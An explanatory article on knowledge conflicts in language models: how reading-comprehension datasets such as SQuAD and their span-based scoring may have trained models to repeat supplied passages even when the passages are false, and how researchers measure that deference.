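# Reading comprehension training and language models' deference to supplied text

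## What it means for a model to defer to a passage

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When a person asks it a question, the answer can come from the model's weights, which are numbers adjusted during training that store many facts, or from text supplied with the question, such as a report the user has pasted in or a web page that a search system has found. When the two disagree, models often repeat the supplied text, even if it is false and the same model answers correctly without it. One explanation is that developers trained models to do this, through exercises in which the supplied text was always right.

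### One question, asked three ways

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) uses the example question "Who did US fight in world war 1?" A model that sees only the question answers Germany, provided its training covered ordinary school history. If the question comes with a sentence stating that the United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917, the model still answers Germany, and nobody can tell from the answer whether it used the sentence. Changing "Germany" to "Taiwan" in that sentence makes it conflict with what the model learned in training, so the answer shows which of the two the model followed.

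The passage is the text that comes with a question, whoever supplied it. An altered passage is one that somebody has edited or written to support a false answer, such as the Taiwan version. A model's stored knowledge is the answer it gives without a passage. Most papers call this "parametric knowledge", and *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a paper on conflicts in code generation, likewise defines it as the model's response to the question in isolation. Stored knowledge in this sense can be wrong. A knowledge conflict occurs when the passage and the stored knowledge give different answers, and deference means giving the passage's answer in such a case. Deference is uncritical when the model defers whether or not the passage is credible. A single reply of "Taiwan" therefore shows deference, but only a comparison of credible and non-credible passages can show that the deference is uncritical.

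A model sometimes has no answer of its own for a passage to override, so a study of deference has to check first what the model answers without the passage. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, asked 31 models for facts without any misleading text and found that the smaller members of one older family, Pythia, could not name the author of a single book in the test set. If such a model repeats a false author from a passage, it is reading the text, with no conflict between the passage and what it knows.

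Many passages reach models through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search component called the retriever picks the documents in a collection that look most relevant to the user's question, and the model receives them along with the question before it answers. Developers use RAG because the knowledge in a model's weights goes out of date and includes little about rare subjects. However, the retriever selects documents for relevance, so it can supply relevant documents that contain false information.

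### When deference is the right behaviour

Whether a model should defer depends on which source is right. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sorts questions into four cases, based on whether the passage supports the correct answer and whether the model's stored answer is correct.

| Passage | Stored knowledge | Conflict? | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No | Give the shared answer |
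| Right | Wrong | Yes | Defer to the passage |
| Wrong | Right | Yes | Keep the stored answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Only if the two errors differ | Decline to answer |

Deference helps most when the model is out of date. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of football's world champions. Argentina held the title from 2022 until Spain won the 2026 final, so a model whose training ended before that match has learned the wrong team, and a passage reporting the result corrects the error. Deference does harm when the passage is false. In May 2024 a search engine displayed advice to add glue to pizza sauce. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, trace the advice to a joke in a forum thread, which the answer had reproduced faithfully.

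If the passage and the model's own answer are both wrong, choosing between them cannot give a correct answer. Huang and colleagues don't require a model to be right in this case, but it still limits their scores. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly by itself can score at most 60% when every passage is false. Pham and Tran let the model abstain for zero points, and they award one point for a correct answer and deduct one for a wrong answer. An answer with probability *q* of being right is then worth 2*q* − 1 points on average, so the model should give it only when *q* is above one half.

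The model is not told which of the four cases it is in. It might follow a simple rule, such as always deferring. Suppose that exactly one source is right in every conflict, and that the passage is right in a share π of conflicts. A model that always defers then scores π − (1 − π), or 2π − 1, per question. In a well-kept archive where π is 0.9, it scores 0.8. On poor web pages where π is 0.3, it scores −0.4, while a model that ignored every passage would score +0.4. Pham and Tran prove more generally that the score of any rule fixed in advance is a straight line in π, and that the best attainable score is a convex curve that none of these lines rises above. A model therefore needs some estimate of how often its passages are right.

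The size of the disagreement between the passage and the model's stored knowledge cannot replace that estimate, because it shows that the two conflict but not which is right. Pham and Tran measured how far a false context shifted the predictions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, for the first word of its answer. The shift averaged 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong.

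### Ignoring, distraction and uncritical deference

Ignoring a relevant passage is one of three faults that are easily confused. *Harnessing the Unseen*, a 2025 paper on models that accept very long inputs, found that when the supplied text conflicted with models' stored knowledge, they relied on that knowledge more often as the text grew longer.

A model can also lose a correct answer when it is given irrelevant text. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026) tests GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and several smaller models on facts about public companies. Its distraction rate is the share of questions that a model answers correctly with no passage but gets wrong when given an irrelevant one. The paper reports a separate misleading rate for false passages, where the fault is uncritical deference.

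The annotation guide in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) has a single label, "distracting", for both documents that contradict the correct answer and documents that merely discuss something else about the same people or places.

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, show that cases under such a label can differ greatly. They wrote 959 multiple-choice questions and gave each one two misleading passages that point to the same wrong answer. If the question asks for California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015, one passage truthfully gives the figure for January 1, 2016, and the other falsely assigns that figure to 2015. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly without a passage. Across six open models, the true but misplaced passage led to the wrong answer in 29.3% of cases and the false passage in 75.4%. When they added a passage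 stating the correct answer, the first figure fell to 0.9% and the second (on nearly the same questions) to 21.0%.

The two errors call for different skills. A careful reader can catch the misplaced passage from the date in the text, but the model needs stored knowledge or a second source to catch the false one, because nothing in that passage shows it is false. Training a model to stick more closely to its passages should make it ignore them less often, but should also make uncritical deference worse.

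### Measuring deference

The simplest measure of deference is context reliance, the share of knowledge conflicts in which the model gives the passage's answer. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (*Rewired or Gated?*, 2026) measure it using prompts that contain assertions such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball."

Longpre and colleagues, who introduced a method for swapping names in passages, use a memorization ratio that runs in the opposite direction. They take questions that a model answers correctly with the original passage, show it the altered passage, and sort its replies into the original answer, the substitute answer and anything else. The ratio is

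M = p_original / (p_original + p_substitute)

where each *p* is the fraction of replies of that kind. Suppose a model reads 100 altered passages and gives 30 original answers, 50 substitute answers and 20 others. Then M = 30 / (30 + 50) = 0.375. Context reliance, if all 100 cases are true conflicts, is 50 / 100, or 0.5.

M excludes the 20 other replies, so a model that gave 3 original answers, 5 substitutes and 92 other replies would also score 0.375, although it behaves very differently from the first. This exclusion matters more with chat models, which sometimes decline to choose. Pandere and colleagues found that one model, Gemma, gave neither answer on 48 prompts after its developers tuned it to follow instructions, and on none before. The selection of questions is a smaller problem, because a correct answer with the original passage in view does not prove that the model had the answer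 in its weights.

Both measures also depend on a judgement about what a model ought to do. Longpre and colleagues write, "Ideally, the model should preference the *Substitute* answer", so they count it as a success when a model names Taiwan as America's enemy in the First World War because the altered passage does. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, call the share of passage-based answers "counterfactual accuracy" and treat a fall in it as a failure. This view suits some of their test items. One asks the model to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that the phrase ends in "heavy", and a model that writes "fonder" has disobeyed the user. Altered passages also let researchers test whether a model will accept new facts without waiting for real facts to change.

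But an altered passage can represent misinformation equally well. Longpre and colleagues come close to saying so when they concede that a model may have good reason to doubt their most absurd substitutions, such as a passage in which the United Nations guards the gates of heaven.

The same deference can appear as high context reliance in one paper and as low accuracy in another that scores answers against the truth. Huang and colleagues report accuracy separately for true and for false passages. A model that always answers "Taiwan" in such cases gets zero accuracy on the false ones, even though its memorization ratio is a perfect zero. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also scores against the truth, and reports 15.0% accuracy for a standard RAG system that was given common misconceptions as if it had retrieved them.

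How much a model relies on context also depends on how the question is phrased. Fouilhé and colleagues placed a false statement about a country's capital before a question and varied only the phrasing of the question. For one model, Qwen3-14B, the rate of stored answers differed by 95 percentage points between a plain question-and-answer format and a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". Figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the prompts match.

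### The hypothesis and its rival

A chat model goes through at least two rounds of training. In the first, the developer trains it on a vast body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. The result is a base model, which can continue a document but has not been trained to be helpful. Fine-tuning is any further training of that model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on pairs of requests and good responses, and some of the requests include a passage that the response has to use.

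According to the hypothesis, this later training, together with older training in reading comprehension, taught models to defer uncritically. Researchers trained models on questions whose answers they had to copy from a passage, trained others to answer from retrieved documents, and gave high scores to answers that agreed with their source. If the passage is always right, training never rewards a model for departing from it. Longpre and colleagues offer some support. They found that a model trained only on passages containing the answer relied less on memorized answers afterwards, and their explanation is that it had come to expect the answer in the passage.

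The main rival explanation is that models learn to defer to a passage from text prediction itself. Documents repeat phrases, so a model that copies from earlier in a document often predicts the next word correctly. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) examined words that a model predicted well even though the text leading up to them was rare in training. In 61% of these cases, the preceding word had appeared earlier in the same text, followed by the same word, compared with 11.2% of other cases.

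Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, trained small models from scratch on invented biographies, with no question-answering exercises. Models trained on documents that stated each fact once learned only to recall facts from their weights. Stating each fact twice in a document, in different words, also taught the models to use a passage, and they consistently followed it when it conflicted with their stored knowledge. Making 1% of the first statements false was enough to shift the models towards relying on stored knowledge in such conflicts as training went on.

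On both accounts, a model defers because earlier text was a reliable guide during training, but the accounts differ over which training taught it to defer, so they lead to different predictions. If later training on passage-based examples taught the habit, base models should show little deference, and context reliance should rise after that training, more so with more examples. Models should also defer to implausible passages, since the examples contained no reason to reject one. If text prediction is enough, base models should already defer, especially on facts they have stored weakly, and later tuning might raise or lower context reliance depending on its data. Both kinds of training could contribute, in which case the question is how much each did.

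Studies comparing models before and after instruction tuning have found both increases and decreases in deference to supplied text. Kim and colleagues found that two base models mostly kept their stored answers before tuning and mostly deferred after it. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* reports that training on examples with passages makes models depend more on what they are given. But in three other model families, Pandere and colleagues found that the tuned versions rejected a false one-sentence claim far more often than the base models did. When the same claim came in a fluent passage of several sentences, both base and tuned models deferred to it at least 88% of the time.

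## How reading comprehension datasets made the passage the only authority

Reading comprehension, the task of answering questions about a short passage, is the oldest training that could have taught models to defer to supplied text. From 2013, researchers published a series of datasets for this task, at first to test programs and soon also to train them. In these datasets, the correct answer is whatever the passage states. The designers usually gave reasons for this rule, but the reasons had little to do with whether the passages were true.

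### Fictional stories and scrambled names

For *MCTest*, Richardson, Burges and Renshaw (2013) paid online workers to write short stories for young children, with four multiple-choice questions about each. The larger of their two sets has 500 stories and 2,000 questions. Each story was 150 to 300 words long, and the software rejected any that contained words a seven-year-old was unlikely to know. The stories had to be fictional so that a program would have to find the answers in the text rather than look them up in a source such as Wikipedia.

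In one story, James the Turtle orders 15 bags of fries at a fast food restaurant and heads home without paying. The program being tested has to say what James did after he ordered the fries, and it would fail if it rejected the story because turtles don't buy fries. A made-up story can't be checked against outside facts, so treating the passage as the only authority does no harm in this setting.

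Five hundred stories were too few to train a neural network. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) generated about a million questions automatically from CNN and Daily Mail news articles. Both sites summarise each article in a few bullet points. The researchers removed one name from a bullet point and asked the program to fill the gap using the article.

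Because news is about the real world, a program might fill in the blank in a question without reading the article. The dataset's creators give the example of a Daily Mail headline about a bra that helps women "beat breast X". Any program that has processed enough of the newspaper will supply "cancer", whatever the article states. To prevent this, they replaced every name with an arbitrary marker. A BBC producer, for example, became "ent193". They reshuffled the markers each time the program loaded an example, so it could not build up knowledge about "ent193". They also dropped questions whose answers did not appear in the article. *Bidirectional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*, a 2016 paper that introduced a popular reading model, likewise explains that the markers force a model to refer to the article.

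Training on this data could hardly teach a model what to do in a knowledge conflict, because the markers left it with almost no stored knowledge about the people and places in the article. It could, however, teach the model that the answer is always in the text. Hermann and colleagues did not recommend this as a way to build a useful product, and remarked that a production system would naturally benefit from every available source of information. *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* (2016) also noted the task's "somewhat artificial character".

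### Building SQuAD

The next step was to have people write enough questions for training. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) randomly selected 536 of the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles ranked highest by incoming links. They removed images and tables and discarded paragraphs shorter than 500 characters, leaving 23,215 paragraphs.

Online workers in the United States and Canada then wrote the questions, for $9 an hour. They spent about four minutes on each paragraph, typed up to five questions, and highlighted the answer to each one in the text. The instructions told them to choose the smallest segment that answered the question. A reminder above every paragraph asked them to use their own words, and the interface disabled copying and pasting. This produced 107,785 questions with answers. For example, one paragraph explains that precipitation is condensed water vapour that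 "falls under gravity". One question was "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer was "gravity".

Researchers call such a stretch of words a span, and they call the task extractive question answering because the program has to extract its answer from the passage. The span requirement was practical because, as Rajpurkar and colleagues explain, a computer can grade a span more easily than a freely worded answer.

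The workers wrote each question with the paragraph in front of them, so nearly every question had an answer there. Other workers later answered the questions set aside for development and testing, and for 2.6% of these, at least one worker found no answer. The published procedure has no step for checking a paragraph against another source. This probably caused few errors, since heavily linked Wikipedia articles are right about most things. But as a result, a model trained on SQuAD saw very few cases in which it would have done better to disagree with the passage.

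In 9.1% of the examples the researchers inspected, a reader still needed outside knowledge to connect the question's wording with the passage's. For example, one question asks which "governing bodies" have veto power, and the paragraph mentions the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union without calling them governing bodies. The model needs stored knowledge to interpret this passage, but not to check whether it is true.

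Other researchers soon wrote the assumption into the definition of the task. *Multi-Perspective Context Matching for Machine Comprehension* (Wang, Mi and colleagues, 2016) defines an example as a question, "a passage containing the answer" and the correct span within that passage.

### The span model and a false passage

A program that answers SQuAD questions has to choose where the answer starts and where it ends. *BERT* (2018) describes a simple and widely copied way to do this. BERT is a language model that learned from books and Wikipedia by filling in hidden words. For SQuAD, the model reads the question and the passage together and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Call the vector for the passage's *k*-th token T_k. Fine-tuning adds two more vectors, S for the start of the answer and E for the end. The probabilities that the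 answer starts at token *i* and ends at token *j* are

p_start(i) = exp(S · T_i) / Σ_k exp(S · T_k)

p_end(j) = exp(E · T_j) / Σ_k exp(E · T_k)

where both sums run over the tokens of the passage. The products S · T_i and E · T_j are scores, and the formulas turn them into positive numbers that add up to one. If the worker highlighted the span from token *i* to token *j*, the loss for that example is

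L = −log p_start(i) − log p_end(j)

Training reduces this loss. At test time, the model returns the span with the highest total score, S · T_i + E · T_j, among spans that do not end before they start.

Suppose the question is again whom the United States fought in the First World War, and the passage reads "America fought Taiwan in 1917". The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Token | Start score | p_start | End score | p_end |
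|---|---|---|---|---|
| America | 1 | 0.044 | 0 | 0.033 |
| fought | 0 | 0.016 | 0 | 0.033 |
| Taiwan | 4 | 0.880 | 3 | 0.659 |
| in | 0 | 0.016 | 0 | 0.033 |
| 1917 | 1 | 0.044 | 2 | 0.242 |

A worker following the SQuAD instructions would highlight "Taiwan", because the passage gives it as the answer. The loss, using natural logarithms, is then −log 0.880 − log 0.659 = 0.128 + 0.417 = 0.545, and the model returns "Taiwan".

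The same model may have "Germany" in its weights, but it cannot give that answer because only tokens in the passage receive scores. Its probabilities also cannot reflect a general distrust of the passage. If its stored knowledge lowered every start score by 3, every exponential in the numerator and denominator would shrink by a factor of about 20, so the probabilities would not change.

Stored knowledge could instead lower the score of the false word alone. If the start score of "Taiwan" fell from 4 to 1, its start probability would drop to 0.268, and the lost probability would go to other words in the passage, none of which is the right answer either. The loss would rise from 0.545 to 1.735. The slope of the loss with respect to that score is p_start − 1, here −0.732, so the next training step would raise the score of "Taiwan" again. The model has no output that means "this passage is wrong",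 and the loss does not reward representing that fact internally.

This argument only partly explains today's models. SQuAD contains few false passages, so training on it seldom punished models for resisting falsehoods, though it didn't reward them for it. Current chat models also write their answers freely instead of pointing to a span, so they can reply "Germany" or object to the passage. But a developer who uses SQuAD to train such a model will normally keep the highlighted words as the target answer.

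### Exact match and F1

The two SQuAD scores have also outlived the span model. Exact match is the percentage of answers that are identical to one of the workers' answers, once punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the" have gone. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the share of the model's words that appear in the worker's answer, with recall, the share of the worker's words that appear in the model's:

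F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a question has several accepted answers, the model's score for that question is its highest F1 against any of them, and its score on the dataset is the average over all questions.

One pair of answers in *SQuAD* shows how exact match and F1 differ. If the model answers "monsoon trough" and the worker highlighted "movement of the monsoon trough", the exact match score is 0. The F1 score is 0.67, because precision is 2/2 and recall is 2/4 (not counting "the"). Disagreements like this kept human scores at 77.0% for exact match and 86.8% for F1.

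Both scores measure how closely an answer matches the words highlighted in the passage, whether or not those words are true. In the Taiwan example, "Taiwan" earns full marks on both and "Germany" earns zero. A reply in the model's own words, such as "Taiwan, according to the passage, but this is wrong", has eight words, not counting "the". Only one of them matches, so the reply scores zero on exact match and 0.22 on F1. A developer who selects models by these scores will therefore prefer one that repeats the falsehood without comment to one that reports it and objects.

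### Complaints about the format

Researchers criticised span answers almost at once, mainly because the questions were too easy to answer by matching words. Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *NewsQA*, tested a crude method that picks the sentence sharing the most words with the question, giving more weight to rare words. On SQuAD, it picked the sentence containing the answer 79.4% of the time. To keep workers from just rephrasing sentences in their own dataset, they showed one group only the headline and summary points of a CNN article and had them write questions about what the full article might contain. A second group received the full article and highlighted the answers. On these questions, the method picked the right sentence only 35.4% of the time.

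Since the first group had not read the article, some of their questions had no answer in it. The second group could choose a "null" answer in such cases, and they agreed on it for 9.5% of the questions. Trischler and colleagues thought it important for a model to recognise when its information is inadequate, but they excluded these questions from their experiments and left the problem for later work.

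Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *RACE*, went further and objected to span answers altogether. They wrote that restricting answers to stretches of the passage "may be unrealistic" and may not be intuitive even for people, and cited low human exact-match scores of about 80% on SQuAD and 46.5% on NewsQA. These scores are weaker evidence than they look because they partly reflect the grading. Trischler and colleagues had already explained that exact match counts "1996" as wrong when the expected answer is "in 1996".

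Lai and colleagues' other argument, that nobody can ask for a summary or the author's attitude if the answer must be a phrase from the passage, is more convincing. They collected nearly 98,000 questions from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18, each with four possible answers that didn't have to use the passage's wording. By their count, 59.2% of the questions required reasoning, compared with 20.5% in SQuAD. The best models of the time scored 43%, while Lai and colleagues estimated the human ceiling at 95%.

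RACE changed the form of the answer but kept the passage as the only authority. It excluded questions that a reader could not answer from the text alone, such as those that relied on a picture. It lists outside knowledge among the skills tested, but most of the questions in that category involve simple arithmetic. For example, one passage says a park is open from 8 am to 5 pm, and the pupil has to work out that it is open for nine hours. Critics of SQuAD had complained that models could find the answer in the passage without understanding it, but they had not raised the question of whether the passage should be believed.

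### What "no answer" means

Rajpurkar and Liang, two of SQuAD's designers, and their colleague Jia argued in *Know What You Don't Know* (2018) that if the passage always contains the answer, a model can pick the span that seems most related to the question without checking that the passage supports it. Their SQuAD 2.0 dataset adds 53,775 questions that the accompanying paragraphs do not answer.

Workers had to write questions that were "impossible to answer based on the paragraph alone" but concerned people, places or things it mentioned. They also had to mark a phrase in the paragraph that looked like a plausible answer. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling, without naming it, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The worker asked for the treaty's name and marked "Bald Eagle Protection Act".

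The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 showed that models had relied on the shortcut. The best model tested scored 66.3% F1 on this dataset, compared with 89.5% for people. The same kind of model had scored 85.8% on the original dataset. A program that never answered would have scored 48.9%, because declining to answer earns full marks on an unanswerable question. When models wrongly answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the plausible but incorrect answer that the worker had marked in the passage.

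*BERT* adds the new option by letting the answer "start" and "end" at a special marker in front of the input. If C is the vector for that marker, the score for "no answer" is

s_null = S · C + E · C

and the model gives its best span only if the span's score exceeds s_null + τ. The threshold τ is a number that the developers choose to maximise F1 on a set of development questions.

This removes one of the obstacles in the Taiwan example, because general distrust of a passage can now change the model's output. The best span there scores 4 + 3 = 7, so with s_null = 1 and τ = 0 the model answers "Taiwan". If stored knowledge lowered every start and end score in the passage by 4, the best span would score −1 and the model would decline to answer.

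But the labels do not reward the model for learning this. "America fought Taiwan in 1917" answers the question, so a worker following the SQuAD 2.0 instructions would still highlight "Taiwan", and training would still push the scores back up. The "no answer" label means that the passage does not contain an answer. A model could use it to report that the passage is mistaken only if somebody trained it on mistaken passages with that label, and even then a user could not tell whether the model meant that the passage was mistaken or that it lacked an answer.

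Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang examined 100 unanswerable questions. In 21, the crowdworker had changed a name, number or date, for instance by asking about a fourth climate report when the paragraph gives figures from the third. Another 20 used an antonym, and 9 added or removed a negation. In these cases the worker altered the question and left the Wikipedia paragraph unchanged. A model can learn from such questions to compare a question with a passage, but they give it no practice in comparing the passage with what it already knows.

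That skill still helps with passages that are true but don't answer the question, such as the one giving California's minimum wage for the wrong year. Training on SQuAD 2.0 should help a model reject these, but not a passage that states a false figure for the right year.

In the original SQuAD, the passage's answer took precedence over the model's own. SQuAD 2.0 made the passage's authority stricter in one respect, by also requiring the model to give no answer when the passage doesn't contain one. A sample question asks who discovered *Y. pestis*, the plague bacterium, but the paragraph reports only that a variant of it caused the Black Death. The correct response is "no answer", and a model that names the discoverer, Alexandre Yersin, from its weights gets no credit.

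### Questions from people who wanted to know

Hermann and colleagues generated their questions automatically, and the other datasets got theirs from paid workers or teachers. *Natural Questions* (2019), by Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, used queries people had typed into Google. An annotator received a query and a Wikipedia page from the top five search results, and marked a long answer, usually a paragraph, and a short answer, such as a name. If the page contained neither, the annotator marked "null". The dataset has 307,373 training examples. The task was not easy for people, and Google reports a human upper bound of 87% F1 for the long answers and 76% for the short ones.

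The workers who wrote SQuAD's questions wanted to know, at most, what a paragraph stated. *Natural Questions* uses questions that people typed into a search engine to find out a fact, but it also records what is on the page as the answer. If the page is out of date, so is the label, and a model that gives the newer answer from its weights is marked wrong.

The "null" label also covers several problems. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) examined 800 unanswerable questions from this dataset and a multilingual one. Some had an answer elsewhere on the web, but the search had not supplied the right article. Others were too vague to answer, and some rested on a false assumption. A helpful person would respond to each kind differently, and would point out the false assumption, but a model trained on "null" learns one response for all of them.

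### Why separate reading from recall?

There is good reason to judge answers by the passage alone. A test of reading has to exclude answers from memory, because a correct answer about a true passage could come from either the passage or memory.

The rule also suits many real tasks. A lawyer who asks what a contract requires wants the terms of that contract, even if similar contracts usually have different ones. If a fact-checker asks whether a document supports a claim, a model that adds its own knowledge could confirm a claim that the document never makes. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, make this argument for claim verification and for RAG, which they say presumes that the supplied text is more authoritative or more current than the model's knowledge.

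A SQuAD training example does not show whether the task is to report what the passage says or to state what is true. The question "What causes precipitation to fall?" contains no phrase such as "according to the passage", and if the passage is true, "gravity" is correct either way. A model could therefore fit the data by learning to repeat whatever the passage states, or by learning to use passages as evidence about the world. These two strategies produce different answers only when a passage is false, and SQuAD has very few false passages, so only experiments on trained models can show which strategy they learned.

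Basmov and colleagues defend separating reading from recall, but they think altered passages are a poor way to do it. If a model gives a wrong answer about an altered passage, it may have misread the text, or it may have read it correctly and relied on its own knowledge instead. They propose using imaginary facts, which a model's knowledge neither supports nor contradicts. Their proposal is close to the fictional stories of Richardson and colleagues and, as they acknowledge, similar to the scrambled names of Hermann and colleagues.

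They started with 50 simple questions that ChatGPT answered correctly from memory, and wrote three versions of a one-sentence passage for each. The first is true: Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights. In the second, which is false, she fought for immigrants' rights. In the third, a made-up people called the Zogloxians fought for women's rights, and the question asks about them. Following the rules of SQuAD 2.0, the prompts asked for the shortest span that answered the question, or "None" if the text did not contain an answer.

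The models, all from 2023, were GPT-4, LLaMA 2, Mixtral and two versions of GPT-3.5. All scored near 100% F1 on the true and the imaginary sentences. On the false ones, GPT-3.5 scored below 70%, and so did GPT-4 with one of its two prompts. Since these models could handle the imaginary sentences, the lower scores must come from the conflict between the false sentences and their stored knowledge. LLaMA 2, Mixtral and GPT-4 with its other prompt were practically unaffected by the conflict, which shows high context reliance when the prompt explicitly asks for the passage's answer.

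The next experiment changed the sentences so that they no longer answered the question. Some were negated ("The Zogloxians did not fight for women's rights"). Others began "It is unlikely that", used "might have", or described a hypothetical case, such as what the Zogloxians would have done in a progressive society. The question was still "What did the Zogloxians fight for?", but the correct response was now "None". Most models handled plain negation, but all of them did much worse on "might have" and on the hypothetical sentences, often replying "women's rights" as if the sentence were a plain statement. ChatGPT ignored the word or clause that cancelled the claim in about 95% of its errors. This looks like the shortcut that SQuAD 2.0 was meant to prevent, in which a model picks the most closely related phrase without checking that the text asserts it. With only 50 questions in each set,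 small differences between models mean little, but the drop on hypothetical sentences was large in every model.

The models' stored knowledge also affected these results. When the cancelled claim was true in the real world, models were more likely to give it as the answer, although the sentence did not assert it. When it was false, most of them were more likely to reply "None", which was correct but apparently for the wrong reason. LLaMA 2 instead gave the answer from its weights more often. An instruction to ignore world knowledge raised most scores but did not remove the pattern.

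The errors on the plain false sentences are the most relevant to deference. Only 7% of them were answers from stored knowledge, such as "The Euro" in reply to a passage stating that Germany's currency is now the Deutsche Mark. In the other 93%, the models replied "None". Basmov and colleagues count these replies as failures, which is correct under the rules of SQuAD 2.0 because the text contains an answer. But the models replied this way mainly when a sentence contradicted their stored knowledge, and the prompt allowed no other way to avoid repeating a false claim.

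## What audits of the training data show

A model trained on SQuAD learns from questions, passages and labels (the answers that training rewards), not from the instructions that the dataset's designers gave to the workers. Whether these examples could teach uncritical deference depends on how often the passages were false and which answers the labels gave in those cases.

### Ten true passages and a false one

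Suppose a developer trains a model on ten examples whose passages are all true. The model could learn a policy of repeating whatever answer the passage states, or a policy of telling the truth whatever the passage states. On these examples, both policies choose the same answer, which is also the label. If the model gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.9 under either policy, the loss under both is −log 0.9 = 0.105 per example, or 1.05 for all ten. Training works by reducing the loss, so these examples cannot move the model from one policy to the other.

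More generally, if y_i is the label of example *i*, the difference in total loss between the two policies is

L_repeat − L_truth = Σ_i [log P_truth(y_i) − log P_repeat(y_i)]

and a term is zero whenever the passage's answer is the true one. A hundred thousand true passages leave the difference at zero, just as ten do.

The developer now adds an eleventh example, the passage stating that the United States fought Taiwan in the First World War. Its label could be the passage's answer ("Taiwan"), the true answer ("Germany") or a flag (a reply that the passage is wrong). This adds another policy, answering normally but flagging any false passage. Suppose that on this example each policy assigns probability 0.9 to its own reply and 0.05 to each of the other two. The total losses over the eleven examples are as follows.

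| Label for the false passage | Repeat the passage | Tell the truth | Flag false passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Taiwan" | 1.16 | 4.05 | 4.05 |
| "Germany" | 4.05 | 1.16 | 4.05 |
| A flag | 4.05 | 4.05 | 1.16 |

A policy's loss rises by 0.105 when the label matches its reply and by 3.00 when it doesn't. Ten true passages could not distinguish the policies, but one false passage does, and its label determines which policy has the lower loss.

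The developer would need many false passages, because a model can memorise one odd example without changing how it treats other passages. "Germany" is also a useful label only if the model already has that fact in its weights. Otherwise, nothing in the input leads to the answer, and the example trains the model to guess.

A model cannot always tell the truth, because it has only the passage and its stored knowledge to rely on. Suppose its stored answer is wrong for three of the ten original questions. A model that always kept its stored answer would have a loss of 7 × 0.105 + 3 × 3.00, or about 9.7, compared with 1.05 for one that repeats the passage. True passages therefore train a model to defer, because the passage is right whenever it conflicts with the stored answer. But a model that rejected only absurd passages would also have a loss of 1.05, since none of the ten is absurd. How the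 trained model responds to an absurd passage depends on its earlier training and on which policy is easier to learn. Repeating the passage may well be easier, because it requires no knowledge of facts.

A small share of false text may be enough to change this, as it was for the small models that Kim, Kim and colleagues trained on invented biographies.

### Did models need the passage?

The argument so far depends on the model needing the passage to predict the label. If it can do so from the question alone, the example does little to teach it to rely on passages, whether they are true or false.

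In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) tested this by corrupting either the passages or the questions in a dataset. For the question-only version, they replaced each passage with random text that still contained the possible answers. For the passage-only version, they kept each passage with its answer but assigned the questions at random. They then trained the same kind of model on the original data and on each corrupted version.

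Besides SQuAD and the CNN articles with scrambled names, the audit used two fill-in-the-blank datasets. In Who-did-What, the model reads a news article and supplies a name missing from another article about the same event. In the Children's Book Test, it reads 20 sentences of a story and fills in a blank in the next one. The figures below are F1 scores for SQuAD and accuracy for the others.

| Dataset | Question and passage | Question only | Passage only |
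|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 79.1% | 4.0% | 14.8% |
| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| Children's Book Test (names) | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |

Models could answer many of the questions in the Children's Book Test and Who-did-What without the passage. On the Children's Book Test's missing verbs, a simpler model even scored higher with the question alone (55.7%) than with the full input (52.5%). Kaushik and Lipton suspect that models trained on Who-did-What had memorised facts about particular people, which the scrambled names in the CNN data were meant to prevent. The comparison makes the CNN data look somewhat better than it is, because a CNN passage offers 26 names on average and a Who-did-What question only 3.5 candidates. Random guesses would be correct about 4% of the time on CNN and 29% on Who-did-What.

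In this audit, SQuAD required the most reading of any dataset, so it was the most able to teach reliance on the passage. But the 4.0% reflects the model as well as the data. QANet was not pretrained on a large body of general text, so it had little stored knowledge to draw on. A current language model can answer some of SQuAD's questions from its weights, and later experiments on instruction tuning sort the examples by whether the model can do so.

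*Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2023) found that automated systems did significantly better than chance on multiple-choice comprehension exams when given only part of the passage, or none of it. The systems could often use general knowledge to rule out wrong options. Training on questions like these rewards a model for combining the passage with what it knows, but never for rejecting the passage.

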